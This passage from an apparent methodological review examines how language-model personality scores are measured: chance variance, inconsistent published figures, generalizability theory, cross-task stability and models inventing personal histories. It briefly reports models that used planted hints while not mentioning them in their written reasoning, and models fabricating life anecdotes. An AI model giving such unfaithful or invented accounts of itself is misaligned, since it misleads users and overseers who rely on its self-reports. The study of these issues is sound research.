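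The collection of essays, the task and the classifier were the same throughout, so only the luck of the seed texts and the generation could make the scores differ. Simple probability predicts how much difference to expect. When half the seed texts come from students with the trait and the student's trait makes no difference, a model's score is (1 + 7*q*) / (1 + *q*), where *q* is the share of flagged texts. If PsyAttention flags each of 120 independent texts with a probability of 0.5, the variance of *q* is

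0.5 × 0.5 / 120 ≈ 0.0021

A small change in *q* changes the score by 6 / (1 + *q*)<sup>2</sup> times as much, or about 2.67 times when *q* is 0.5. The variance of the score is therefore about

2.67<sup>2</sup> × 0.0021 ≈ 0.015

and its standard deviation is about 0.12. Variances of 0.01 to 0.06 are what one would expect from averaging over this many texts.

A classifier that ignored the texts and tossed a weighted coin would be just as stable. If the coin landed on "extraverted" 70 per cent of the time, a model would score about 3.47, with a variance below 0.01, and would almost certainly count as extraverted in all ten runs.

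The agreement about the cut-off has the same explanation. Of the 65 average scores, 43 are more than 0.3 away from the cut-off of 3. With a standard deviation of 0.12, a score that far away will fall on the same side in all ten runs more than 90% of the time. If the published averages are the true values, chance should leave roughly a dozen of the 65 combinations without a unanimous result, not far from the 16 reported.

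Small variances therefore can't rule out that hallucination affects the scores. A model that invents a lonely childhood in a third of its texts will do so at about the same rate in every run, and the effect on its neuroticism score will be just as steady. Meyer and colleagues found that questionnaire answers lean towards one end of the scale, and that lean would also recur in every run.

### Variances that cannot be right

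Some of the published variances are too small to be possible. The following check is a recalculation from the published figures and doesn't appear in the paper. For openness, GLM4 had an average of 2.02 over the ten runs, and one run was above 3. The variance is smallest if that run scored barely more than 3 and the other nine were all equal. Those nine then scored about 1.91 each, and the variance is

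(3 − 2.02)<sup>2</sup> / 9 = 0.107

The paper gives 0.03. Five other results fail the same check, and rounding can't explain any of the gaps.

| Model and trait | Average | Runs above 3 | Smallest possible variance | Published variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4, openness | 2.02 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3, openness | 2.11 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca, openness | 2.31 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.04 |
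| Alpaca, agreeableness | 3.66 | 9 | 0.048 | 0.03 |
| ChatGLM, extraversion | 3.77 | 9 | 0.066 | 0.04 |
| GLM4-Chat, agreeableness | 2.30 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.03 |

Flan-T5's openness figures are inconsistent for another reason. The ten scores average 1.01, and no score can be below 1, so their total is only 0.1 above the minimum. The variance would be largest if one run accounted for all of that 0.1, and even then it would be 0.0009, not the published 0.02.

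The ten-run averages also differ from the paper's main results. GLM4 scores 2.21 for agreeableness in the main results but averages 3.12 over the ten runs, all of which were above 3. The gap of 0.91 is more than four times the standard deviation between runs. ChatGPT scores 3.95 for conscientiousness in the main results but averages 3.22 over the ten runs. It also counts as agreeable (3.43) and neurotic (3.70) in the main results, but it never scored above 3 for either trait in the ten runs.

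ChatGPT's ten-run averages are all within 0.05 of the main scores for Self-alpaca. The paper's comparison with the questionnaire also has Self-alpaca's scores in place of ChatGPT's, so the two models may have been mixed up here too. Whatever the cause, the figures used to show that scores are stable contradict each other by far more than the reported variation between runs.

### The same texts with another scoring tool

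Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score the continuations from nine of the models. For ChatGPT, the table shows the number of flagged texts out of 120 and the published trait scores.

| Trait | Flags, PsyAttention | Flags, GPT-3.5 | Score, PsyAttention | Score, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31 | 45 | 2.23 | 4.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 111 | 41 | 3.95 | 3.93 |
| Extraversion | 118 | 13 | 3.97 | 2.29 |
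| Agreeableness | 88 | 9 | 3.43 | 2.05 |
| Neuroticism | 86 | 41 | 3.70 | 3.97 |

With PsyAttention as the scoring tool, ChatGPT's most prominent trait is extraversion and its least prominent is openness. With GPT-3.5, openness comes first and extraversion second to last. This change is many times larger than any variation between the ten runs.

However, the two columns of scores are not fully comparable. The number of texts flagged as conscientious fell from 111 to 41, but the score barely moved. The openness score of 4.05 is impossible, because the 45 flagged texts average only 3.67 and every unflagged text that counts would lower that average. Of those 45, 30 followed sentences by students with the trait and count as 3, and 15 followed other sentences and count as 5. If the seed texts are reconstructed from the PsyAttention results, the counts give 2.56 for openness and 1.60 for extraversion,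 and ChatGPT has none of the five traits.

The choice of tool also changes how the models compare. Across all five traits, PsyAttention gave 458 flags to Alpaca, 218 to LLaMA and 58 to BLOOM. GPT-3.5 reversed the order, giving 29 to Alpaca, 48 to LLaMA and 110 to BLOOM. The finding that instruction training brings out LLaMA's personality traits is supported by PsyAttention's results but not by GPT-3.5's.

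GPT-3.5 had done hardly better than guessing on the student essays, and the ChatGPT text it rated came from a version of itself, so its disagreement with PsyAttention doesn't prove PsyAttention wrong. But someone who had repeated the test ten times with GPT-3.5 alone would probably have found small variances too, and would have described a quite different ChatGPT.

### Generalizability theory

Changing one thing at a time gives a separate figure for each source of error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates them together and predicts how reliable a score would be with more prompts, raters or repetitions. Its main coefficient is

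*G* = *V*<sub>object</sub> / (*V*<sub>object</sub> + *V*<sub>error</sub>)

*V*<sub>object</sub> is the variance between the things measured, after averaging out everything else. *V*<sub>error</sub> is the variance that changes how they compare with one another. *G* is 1 if there is no such error and close to 0 if nearly all the variance is error.

Kishore works through an example in which English learners write 120 requests to a professor for more time. Three language models rate how appropriate each request is, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Kishore generated the data artificially, so the numbers show how the method works and say nothing about real models. The error variance is

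*V*<sub>error</sub> = *V*<sub>prompt</sub> / *n*<sub>p</sub> + *V*<sub>rater</sub> / *n*<sub>r</sub> + *V*<sub>both</sub> / (*n*<sub>p</sub>*n*<sub>r</sub>) + *V*<sub>run</sub> / (*n*<sub>p</sub>*n*<sub>r</sub>*n*<sub>k</sub>)

for *n*<sub>p</sub> wordings, *n*<sub>r</sub> raters and *n*<sub>k</sub> runs. *V*<sub>prompt</sub> is large if different wordings favour different requests, and *V*<sub>rater</sub> is large if different raters do. *V*<sub>both</sub> covers preferences specific to one combination of wording and rater, and *V*<sub>run</sub> covers random variation between runs. In the example, the variance between requests is 1.089, and the four error terms are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108. With one wording, one rater and one run,

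*G* = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

Five runs shrink only the last term and raise *G* to 0.78. Spreading four ratings over two wordings and two raters gives a *G* of 0.88, with one fewer rating than the five runs.

In the same data, the agreement between repeated runs of a single combination was 0.93. This is much higher than 0.74 because the runs share the peculiarities of one wording and one rater. The ten runs with PsyAttention are the same kind of repetition.

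A second coefficient, dependability, also counts it as error when a wording or rater tends to produce high or low scores across the board. This tendency doesn't affect ranking, but it matters when researchers compare scores with a fixed cut-off. In Kishore's example, a single rating has a dependability of 0.67 and a *G* of 0.74.

Neither coefficient detects an error that all the raters share. Kishore had built a preference for long requests into the simulated models but not into the simulated human raters. For each standard deviation of length, the models' ratings rose about 0.23 points more than the human ratings. Because all three models had this preference, it spread the requests' ratings further apart and raised *G*. The models' average rating still correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating. The preference was visible only when Kishore checked whether the gap between the model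 and human ratings grew with length. The texts that Zhang and colleagues scored differed in average length by up to a hundredfold between models, so a classifier sensitive to length could find large, repeatable differences in "personality" between them.

### Evidence on personality scores

A personality score measures the language model under test, but the texts, prompts and scoring tools used to produce it could have been different. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, varied the prompts. For each trait, they used ten sets of open-ended questions designed to bring it out. They put the questions to small open models, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers from 0 to 100.

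Qwen 2.5 7B had an average extraversion score of 58.8, with a standard deviation of 15.3 between question sets. That deviation is about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or five times the variation that chance would cause in the sentence-continuation scores. The model's agreeableness scores averaged 93.3 and varied by only 0.7, which may be partly because scores so close to the maximum can't vary much. When the researchers changed the trait-eliciting instructions instead of the questions, the standard deviation for extraversion was 9.8.

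Ma and colleagues propose a steadier measure based on persona vectors. They compute a vector for each trait from prompts that encourage and discourage it, then score the trait by how far along this vector the model's internal activity lies when the prompt is neutral. The new scores varied less than the open-ended ones for every model and trait, but the two methods sometimes gave very different scores. Llama 3 8B scored 12 for neuroticism with open-ended questions and 32 with the new method, with standard deviations of about 3 and 1. Both methods are fairly repeatable, but repeating them further wouldn't show which score is closer to the truth.

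Averaging scores over many texts can make a tool useful for comparing models even if it is unreliable on single texts, provided its errors differ from text to text. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings by people and by a group of language models for 300 texts from 25 models. On single texts, the correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. It rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models, reaching 0.78 for guardedness.

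*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) checked its scoring with a second model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini both rated the Big Five traits in dialogues written under 54 conditions, with 20 dialogues per condition. Their ratings agreed moderately to strongly, so the results don't depend much on which of the two did the scoring. The paper adds that this agreement doesn't make the scores equivalent to human judgements. Both raters are chat models, and they may share a bias toward the same style.

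### Evidence from other kinds of rating

Larger experiments have divided the variance in ratings of other qualities by source. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They gave each model the same ten prompts and collected 100 answers to each prompt. The table shows the percentage of variance from each source for the originality and number of ideas.

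| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41 | 51 |
| Prompt | 36 | 4 |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12 | 11 |
| Repeated answers to the same prompt | 11 | 34 |

The same answers thus give quite different breakdowns depending on what the researchers score. Much of the effect on originality came from prompts that changed the task, such as one telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 models with that prompt but as low as 11th with others. Rephrasing the basic prompt or adding typos made no significant difference.

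*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models' preferences between countries, on questions such as which has "better vibes". Rewording the prompt for Llama 3.3 70B significantly changed a country's position in 9 per cent of comparisons, while changing the kind of text the model was writing did so in 36 per cent. Changing the temperature had very little effect. A researcher who tests only paraphrases and temperatures may therefore overestimate how stable a score is.

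A score can depend as much on the model that rates a text as on the text itself. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models score transcripts of earnings calls. Differences between transcripts on which the models agreed accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in sentiment scores, but only 13 per cent in integrity scores. For a measure of how specific the answers were, the share was 4 per cent, even though the models were given an explicit counting rule. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by having different models rate the same people, with several prompt templates and answer formats. Agreement on extraversion may be closer to that on sentiment than to that on integrity, but only testing several tools would show whether it is.

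### How many repetitions are enough

The recommended number of samples varies widely because the tasks differ. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96 per cent of the variance was between responses and only 4 per cent between repeated forecasts from the same response, so three forecasts were plenty. Haase and colleagues found that average originality settled quickly, but they recommend at least 50 answers to capture the full spread, including rare, exceptional ones.

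Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, chose 190 repetitions for a study in which models rated how strongly they would express certain emotions. To choose this number, they first collected 300 answers to one prompt. For each sample size from 10 to 200, they drew two random samples from this pool and tested whether they differed significantly, repeating this 20 times. They looked for the smallest size at which none of the 20 pairs differed significantly.

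This procedure doesn't measure precision. Both samples come from the same pool, so any significant difference is a false alarm, and a test at the usual 5 per cent level produces a false alarm about one time in 20 whatever the sample size. The chance of getting none in 20 tests is about 36 per cent, whether the sample size is 10 or 200. A sample of 190 is probably more than enough for most purposes, but this test can't show that.

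A better way is to decide how precise the average has to be. For a 95 per cent margin of error of *m*, the number of independent texts required is

*n* = (1.96 × *s* / *m*)<sup>2</sup>

If trait scores have a standard deviation (*s*) of 1 on a five-point scale, a researcher needs about 96 texts for a margin of error of 0.2 and about 384 for a margin of 0.1. A pilot of a few dozen texts gives a usable estimate of *s*. The formula covers only variation between texts, so the researcher still has to allow for differences between prompts and between scoring tools.

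### A design that separates the model from the noise

A study of ten language models could give every model the same 60 seed texts, drawn from three collections of human writing. Each model would continue each seed text three times under each of two wordings of the instruction, producing 360 texts. Three different kinds of scoring tool, such as a dictionary, a trained classifier and a chat model, would then score all 3,600 texts.

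The tools use different scales, so the researchers would first have each one score human texts on the same topics, cut to similar lengths. They could then express each language model's score as the number of human standard deviations from the human average. A statistical model would estimate how much of the variance comes from the language models, seed texts, collections, wordings, tools and combinations of these. Differences between the language models that persist across the other conditions would be the best candidates for differences in disposition.

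The three continuations are there because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out in its work on benchmarks, a design with a single run can't tell random variation from a real interaction between the conditions. The same paper shows why one scoring tool is never enough. If tools differ in which models they favour, more texts don't reduce that error at all. Suppose its variance is 0.02. With one tool, two models would have to differ by at least

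1.96 × √(2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.39

human standard deviations before the difference stood out from this error, even with a million texts. With three tools, the figure falls to about 0.23.

Three tools is still a small sample. In Kishore's example, which had three raters, the 95 per cent interval for the variance in their overall severity ran from 0.02 to 4.14. Researchers could add more tools or limit their conclusions to the three they used. They should also keep all the texts so that others can score them with future tools. When a new version of a model appears, they should repeat the study.

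Finally, readers would rate a few hundred of the texts without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers could subtract the readers' ratings from the tools' scores and test whether the difference grows with a text's length, its politeness or the number of personal details. If it does, they would have found an error that all three tools share and that resampling could not have revealed.

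## Whether the profile survives a different writing task

The definition of a trait in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* requires consistency both over time and "across relevant situations". Someone who is lively at parties but silent everywhere else is not very extraverted. Likewise, a language model that scores high on extraversion when it continues student essays should also score fairly high when it answers a forum post or describes a working day. If it doesn't, the score describes only how the model writes in that one task.

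### How far people vary

People also vary from moment to moment. Psychologists distinguish traits from personality states, which are how someone thinks, feels and behaves at a given moment. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, more than 900 people reported their states repeatedly over six days. Differences between people made up only 16 per cent of the variance in extraversion and 26 per cent in neuroticism and agreeableness. The rest was variation between reports by the same person.

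These figures are compatible with stable traits because averages vary much less than single moments. If a share ρ of the variance lies between people, an average over *k* moments has a reliability of

*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

provided the moments are a random sample of the person's life. With ρ = 0.2, a single moment has a reliability of 0.2, and an average over 30 moments has one of 0.88.

The variation also has a pattern, which the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda described with "if … then …" rules. For example, if a person is under stress, then they may become anxious, and if they are in company, then they may become more outgoing. Two people can have the same average extraversion when one is lively with friends and quiet in meetings and the other is the reverse. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes testing such rules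 on language models.

A fair test therefore has to compare how much a language model's scores vary across tasks with how much people's scores vary across the same tasks, not require the model to score the same in every task.

### Posts and replies on Twitter

*Identifying Multiple Personalities in Large Language Models with External Evaluation* (Song, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt at such a comparison. It uses the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people into 16 types by four two-way choices: extraversion or introversion (E or I), sensing or intuition (S or N), thinking or feeling (T or F), and judging or perceiving (J or P). For example, an ESTJ and an INFP differ on all four.

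Their classifier was a version of Llama 2 7B that they had fine-tuned on the PersonalityCafe dataset. The dataset contains 50 posts from each of 8,675 members of an internet forum about personality types, labelled with the member's four-letter type. On posts by members it had not seen, the classifier got 93 per cent of the letters right, and it got all four right for 81 per cent of members.

ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 each wrote 4,500 posts about recent news events and 5,000 replies to existing tweets. The classifier needs 50 texts at a time, so the researchers drew 100 random sets of 50 from the posts and another 100 from the replies. The table shows the most frequent type.

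| Model | Posts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | INFJ | INFJ |
| Llama 2 7B | ESTJ | INFP |
| Llama 2 13B | ESTJ | INFP |
| Llama 2 70B | ESTJ | INFJ |

The Llama models changed three or all four letters. ChatGPT kept its leading type, but the classifier split its posts almost evenly between INFJ and INFP, and labelled nearly all sets of its replies INFJ. Song and colleagues then applied the same procedure to tweets by eight unnamed celebrities. Seven had the same leading type in posts and replies. The researchers conclude that people, unlike language models, have a consistent personality in the two roles.

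### Problems with the celebrity comparison

The classifier labelled seven of the eight celebrities INFJ from their posts and six from their replies. It probably tends to label celebrity tweets INFJ, since so many people from different fields are unlikely to share one of 16 types. That tendency would produce matches between posts and replies even if the people were not consistent at all. Shuffling the replies at random among the eight celebrities would give 5.4 matches on average, and one shuffle in eight would give seven, as many as the real pairs did.

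Unlike the models, the celebrities also chose their own topics, and they probably posted and replied about much the same things. The models posted about the news but replied to tweets on ten set topics, including Bitcoin, food and fitness, so their topics changed when they switched from posting to replying. A tweet that sums up a news story will usually be more factual than a reply to someone's tweet about dinner, and this difference alone could change a model's result from T to F. Staff may also write or edit some celebrities' tweets. A better comparison group would be ordinary people who tweet about the same news summaries and reply to the same tweets as the models.

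The classifier's high accuracy may not carry over to tweets. Members of a forum about personality types are likely to mention their own type, and Song and colleagues do not describe removing such mentions from the training posts. A classifier that had learned to spot them would do well on the forum but would not have that clue in a tweet about Bitcoin. The accuracy of Song and colleagues' classifier on the celebrities' tweets is unknown because nobody has their true types. The 100 sets can't establish that accuracy because, like a bootstrap, they show only how much the result depends on which texts the researchers drew.

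The change in the Llama models is still too large to be luck, and a likely explanation is register, the linguistic term for the variety of language people use in a particular situation, such as news reporting or casual conversation. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) had seven open chat models write in five registers and counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as past-tense verbs and adjectives. The models that came closest to human writing in one register were often not the closest in another. Rewording the conversation prompt did not change the models' ranking.

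A person's grammar and vocabulary also change with register, so a classifier that relies on them could give the same person different types for a news post and a reply. But some habits persisted across registers. Models from the same family tended to write alike, and nearly all the models turned verbs into nouns ("the completion of" for "completing") more often than people do. A model can therefore have a recognisable style in every task even if its trait scores change.

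### Continuing half an essay

Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025), in *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, used the same student essays as Zhang and colleagues. They gave two models the first half of each of more than 2,000 essays and asked for 24 more sentences "in the same style and tone". The models were Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size trained to write out its reasoning. In a second condition, the prompt also listed the student's Big Five traits.

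The researchers scored the texts with a publicly available classifier built on the language model BERT. For DeepSeek, they scored both the text before the written reasoning and the text after it. The table shows the average scores for three traits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Writer | O | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Llama | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama, traits in prompt | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
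| DeepSeek, before reasoning | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek, after reasoning | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek, traits in prompt, before reasoning | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek, traits in prompt, after reasoning | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

The students scored higher on openness than the models in every condition. Dzhubaeva and colleagues attribute this to the creativity and wandering thoughts of human writers. But in the Reddit study by Sotto Porat and Rabinovich, all six models scored slightly higher on openness than people. That study used different models, a different classifier and a different task, and any of these could have reversed the difference.

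DeepSeek's extraversion and agreeableness scores swapped places within a single answer when the prompt listed the student's traits. Dzhubaeva and colleagues warn that in this condition they may have accidentally scored some of the reasoning as part of the essay. The published effect sizes also imply that the extraversion scores before reasoning had a standard deviation of only about 0.08, although the texts continued essays by students of every personality. The classifier seems to have reacted to something nearly all these texts shared, such as layout or tone.

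The student scores come from the first halves of the essays, whereas the models wrote replacements for the second halves. The students' sentences averaged 20 words in the first half and 14 in the second, which was also easier to read. Scoring the students' second halves would have shown whether their openness also falls as they go on writing.

The instruction to keep the student's style also changes what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues gave a model one sentence and no instruction, which left it free to choose a voice. Half an essay gives the model several hundred words in the student's voice, and a model that imitated it perfectly would get the same scores as the student. A gap between their scores therefore reflects imperfect imitation as much as a trait of the model. Nieth and colleagues similarly avoid continuation tasks because a long human text already contains the patterns that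 the model is supposed to produce. They describe the situation in the prompt instead, which makes the model choose its own wording, but the description can influence that wording more.

### The same persona in different tasks

Other researchers describe a character, or persona, in the prompt and test whether it lasts from one task to another. This measures how well a model keeps to a role, but it also shows how the task affects the scores.

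In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas defined by personality, occupation, mood or politics. The models filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered open questions in chats. GPT-4o then judged which characteristics each text showed. The personas were most consistent in questionnaires, essays and posts. In the chats, the models were no more consistent about the characteristics in their persona than about others the prompt had not mentioned. A persona's consistency in one kind of task was mostly a poor predictor of its consistency in another.

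Part of the inconsistency came from texts that showed no clear sign of a characteristic, which Reusens and colleagues counted as random answers. A model that wrote only about music when asked about music therefore looked inconsistent in its politics. When the prompt didn't specify a characteristic, the models usually came across as happy, conscientious, agreeable and open. This default is a better candidate for the model's own personality than any assigned role.

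In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) put models with a high or low level of one trait into four conversations: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone. In a model's ratings of the conversations, high and low levels differed most clearly in small talk and the joint decision. Word counts showed almost no effect of the situation. Agreeable characters scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four conversations, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7. The apparent effect of context therefore depended on the scoring tool. The rating model's instructions also described the situation, which may have influenced its ratings.

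### Described places and life events

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how a described situation changes trait scores. Four models and two agent programs, which run a model through a series of steps, answered a Big Five questionnaire before and after reading that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or going through one of six life events. Scores for each trait range from 12 to 60.

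Divorce and unemployment had the largest effects. After reading about a divorce, GPT-4o mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism. Descriptions of places mostly lowered its conscientiousness score by about 2 points, but when the same model ran inside the agent program AutoGen, several of them lowered it by close to 20 points. The software around a model can therefore affect its scores more than the situation does.

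The prompt encouraged these changes. It instructed the model to immerse itself in the situation, which "might subtly influence your thoughts and reactions", and included the model's earlier scores and some of its answers. A model that follows instructions will treat this as a request to change something. Yu and colleagues could have tested for this by using the same prompt with a trivial event, such as buying a newspaper.

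They also report that models often change more than ten times as much as people do after life events, but their figures are inconsistent. According to the text, divorce lowered Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness by more than 12 points each. The table of average effects gives 0.071 for Claude and 0.051 for people, which would make the two similar. The experiment shows that a described situation can shift questionnaire answers, but it doesn't provide a reliable comparison with people or any evidence about free text.

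### When the persona explains 90 per cent of the scores

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) scored free text for signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) instead of the Big Five. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, described a working day in the first person. The prompt gave them a persona with strong, moderate or few signs of ADHD, or no persona. Three models rated each description from 0 to 36 without seeing the persona. For a sample of 20 descriptions, their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

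In a second experiment, the models talked about their day over 18 turns, and the raters scored the conversation at three points. The table shows the percentage of variance in the ratings that came from each source.

| Source | Single descriptions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 89.5 | 80.3 |
| Model | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Prompt wording | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Everything else | 7.2 | 13.9 |

The models' questionnaire answers about themselves gave an even more lopsided result in the first experiment, with 92.3 per cent for the persona and 0.3 per cent for the model.

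These percentages depend on how different the researchers made the personas. If the personas' average ratings had been half as far apart, the variance due to persona would have been a quarter as large. With everything else unchanged, the persona's share for single descriptions would have fallen to 68 per cent and the model's would have risen to 8 per cent. With no differences between personas, the model would have accounted for about 25 per cent. The 2.6 per cent therefore doesn't mean that models hardly differ when they write without a persona.

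The calculation also assumes that each model scores higher or lower by the same amount for every persona. With the moderate persona, however, descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 10.0 and those by GPT-5.1 averaged 18.6, a much larger gap than the model's small share suggests. Models may differ more in how they respond to a prompt than in their overall average.

The ratings also changed during the conversations. For the strong persona, they fell from 17.5 after six turns to 14.0 after 18, while the models' self-reports stayed at about 28. The persona may have faded, or the conversations may have drifted to topics that gave it less chance to show.

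### No single personality, or a stable way of varying

Song and colleagues take the change between posts and replies as a sign that a model lacks an enduring personality. Han, Kwon and Gratch think that models adapt to the situation in a regular way, as people do. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) supports the second view. It measured 20 behavioural patterns with four kinds of prompt. A model's profile was repeatable within one kind of prompt but shifted between kinds, for example between making decisions in the first person and giving advice.

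Invented extraversion scores for three models show what would count as a regular pattern.

| Model | News post | Reply | Advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

B is more extraverted than A by the same amount in every task. Both score higher in replies, perhaps only because replies are chattier whoever writes them. A and C have the same average but opposite patterns. If C's pattern returned with new topics, C would vary between tasks in a stable way that its average doesn't show. The pattern would be noise if the order of the scores changed each time.

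To separate these cases, researchers can calculate how far a model's score in a task departs from what its own average and the task's average would predict:

departure = score − model's average − task's average + overall average

For news posts, the departure is −0.33 for A and B, and +0.67 for C. If departures measured with one set of topics correlate strongly with those from another set, the models have stable patterns of their own. Separately, if a model's average over half the tasks predicts its average over the other half, the model has something like a general trait. A model could pass both tests, only one, or neither.

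The data would have to come from perhaps a dozen writing tasks, with every topic used in every task so that topic and task don't vary together. People would have to do the same tasks to show how much variation in scores is normal. Researchers would again need several scoring tools. Some of the tasks should not invite a fictional narrator, because a tool might score the narrator's traits as the model's.

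None of these studies has such data. Song and colleagues changed task and topic together, and their three Llama models are so closely related that they count as little more than one case. The repeatable profiles in *Your LLM, Your Style* and the shared habits within model families make it unlikely that the scores are pure noise. But they do not show that a model's average score on one set of tasks predicts its score on a new one, as a general trait score should. Until someone has tested this, researchers should report trait scores separately for each kind of writing.

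## Invented self-description and what a classifier makes of it

When Sotto Porat and Rabinovich had Llama 3.3 70B reply to a Reddit post about memory loss, one of its comments mentioned "my car accident a few years ago", which the model had invented. The classifier gave the comment a neuroticism score of 0.650, well above the average of 0.450 for the model's comments. To describe the model, a trait score has to depend on something other than the life the model made up.

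### Four meanings of hallucination

Zhang and colleagues define hallucination as "inaccurate or irrelevant responses", and their clearest examples come from the questionnaire. GLM and LLaMA only repeated the prompt, even after the researchers had tried several other prompts. These answers couldn't be scored because neither model had chosen an option. Text mining avoids the problem in this sense, because the model continues a text instead of choosing an option.

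An invented self-description is a first-person statement about a life, body or habits that the model doesn't have. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) describes an example from NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into a conversation between two artificial voices. After a user uploaded an empty file, the voices began to discuss how the senses can mislead people. Without being asked, one of them introduced a personal anecdote with the words "I swear this happened".

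Fiction differs from invented self-description because the prompt asks for it. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich told Llama 3.3 to "behave like several social media users", so its sentence about having had a car accident is fiction. The same sentence would be an invented self-description if the model had written it to someone who wanted help with memory loss. The two cases differ only in the prompt, so a classifier given just the comment will score it 0.650 in both.

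Confabulation is a plausible account of oneself that does not come from the state or disposition it describes. In experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour in language models. When researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, the models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Another possible case is GPT-4 Turbo's explanation to Zheng and colleagues that its creative range was often limited because it felt more comfortable with what it knew.

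### How often models invent a life

Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measured how often a model makes up a past, which Chen calls "self-confabulation". The rate was close to zero in the first test conversations, because the users asked for more and more support and gave the model no reason to talk about itself. Chen then used messages in which a user described an experience and invited the model to respond in kind. A reasoning model invented something about its own life in 36 per cent of its replies to these messages, and in 39 per cent of the reasoning it wrote before replying. The inventions included pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup.

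The rate of invented self-description was 22 per cent with a plain assistant prompt. Telling the model not to claim a past reduced the rate from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, while an unrelated rule did not remove the inventions. The rate therefore depends heavily on what the user writes and what the instructions allow.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked OLMo 2 1B, a small open chat model, to write a diary entry as itself. In 24 of 25 entries, the writer did human things such as walking by a river, waking to birdsong or jogging through a park. The model could write as an AI when asked, since 12 of 25 entries had AI content when the prompt requested the diary of a fictional AI. Šekrst tested only small models, and companies train their large ones much more heavily in the role of an AI assistant, so the rate for large models could be quite different.

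Base models rarely write as an AI. Šekrst sampled 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, which was trained on text from before chatbot transcripts were common, and found first-person claims to be an AI in only 62, all of them accidental. When a base model continues "I miss the way my life used to be a little bit", the "I" is whoever might plausibly write the next sentence.

Chat models normally receive their prompts with markers that show whose turn it is. Šekrst found that leaving out these markers changed what the models wrote about themselves more than any rewording of the question did, and made them write more like base models. A researcher who gives a chat model seed texts without the markers may therefore be scoring a different persona from the one users meet.

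### Whose neuroticism?

Llama 3.3 was answering a post by someone with chronic post-traumatic stress disorder who had trouble remembering things. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich also print replies by a Reddit user and by Claude Sonnet 4. The next table compares each reply's neuroticism score with the average for all comments by the same kind of writer.

| Writer | This reply | Average | Standard deviations above average |
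|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user | 0.677 | 0.512 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.714 | 0.518 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.650 | 0.450 | 2.3 |

All three replies score about two standard deviations above average for neuroticism, probably because of the post, since anyone who answers it sympathetically will write about forgetting, trauma and frustration. When the post was a cheerful one about spending less on holiday presents, a Reddit user's reply scored 0.376, GPT-4.1's scored 0.364 and Qwen2.5's scored 0.296. GPT-4.1 invented a family in that reply, so an invented life doesn't by itself raise the neuroticism score.

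Llama 3.3's score can be split into three parts:

0.650 = 0.512 + 0.165 − 0.027

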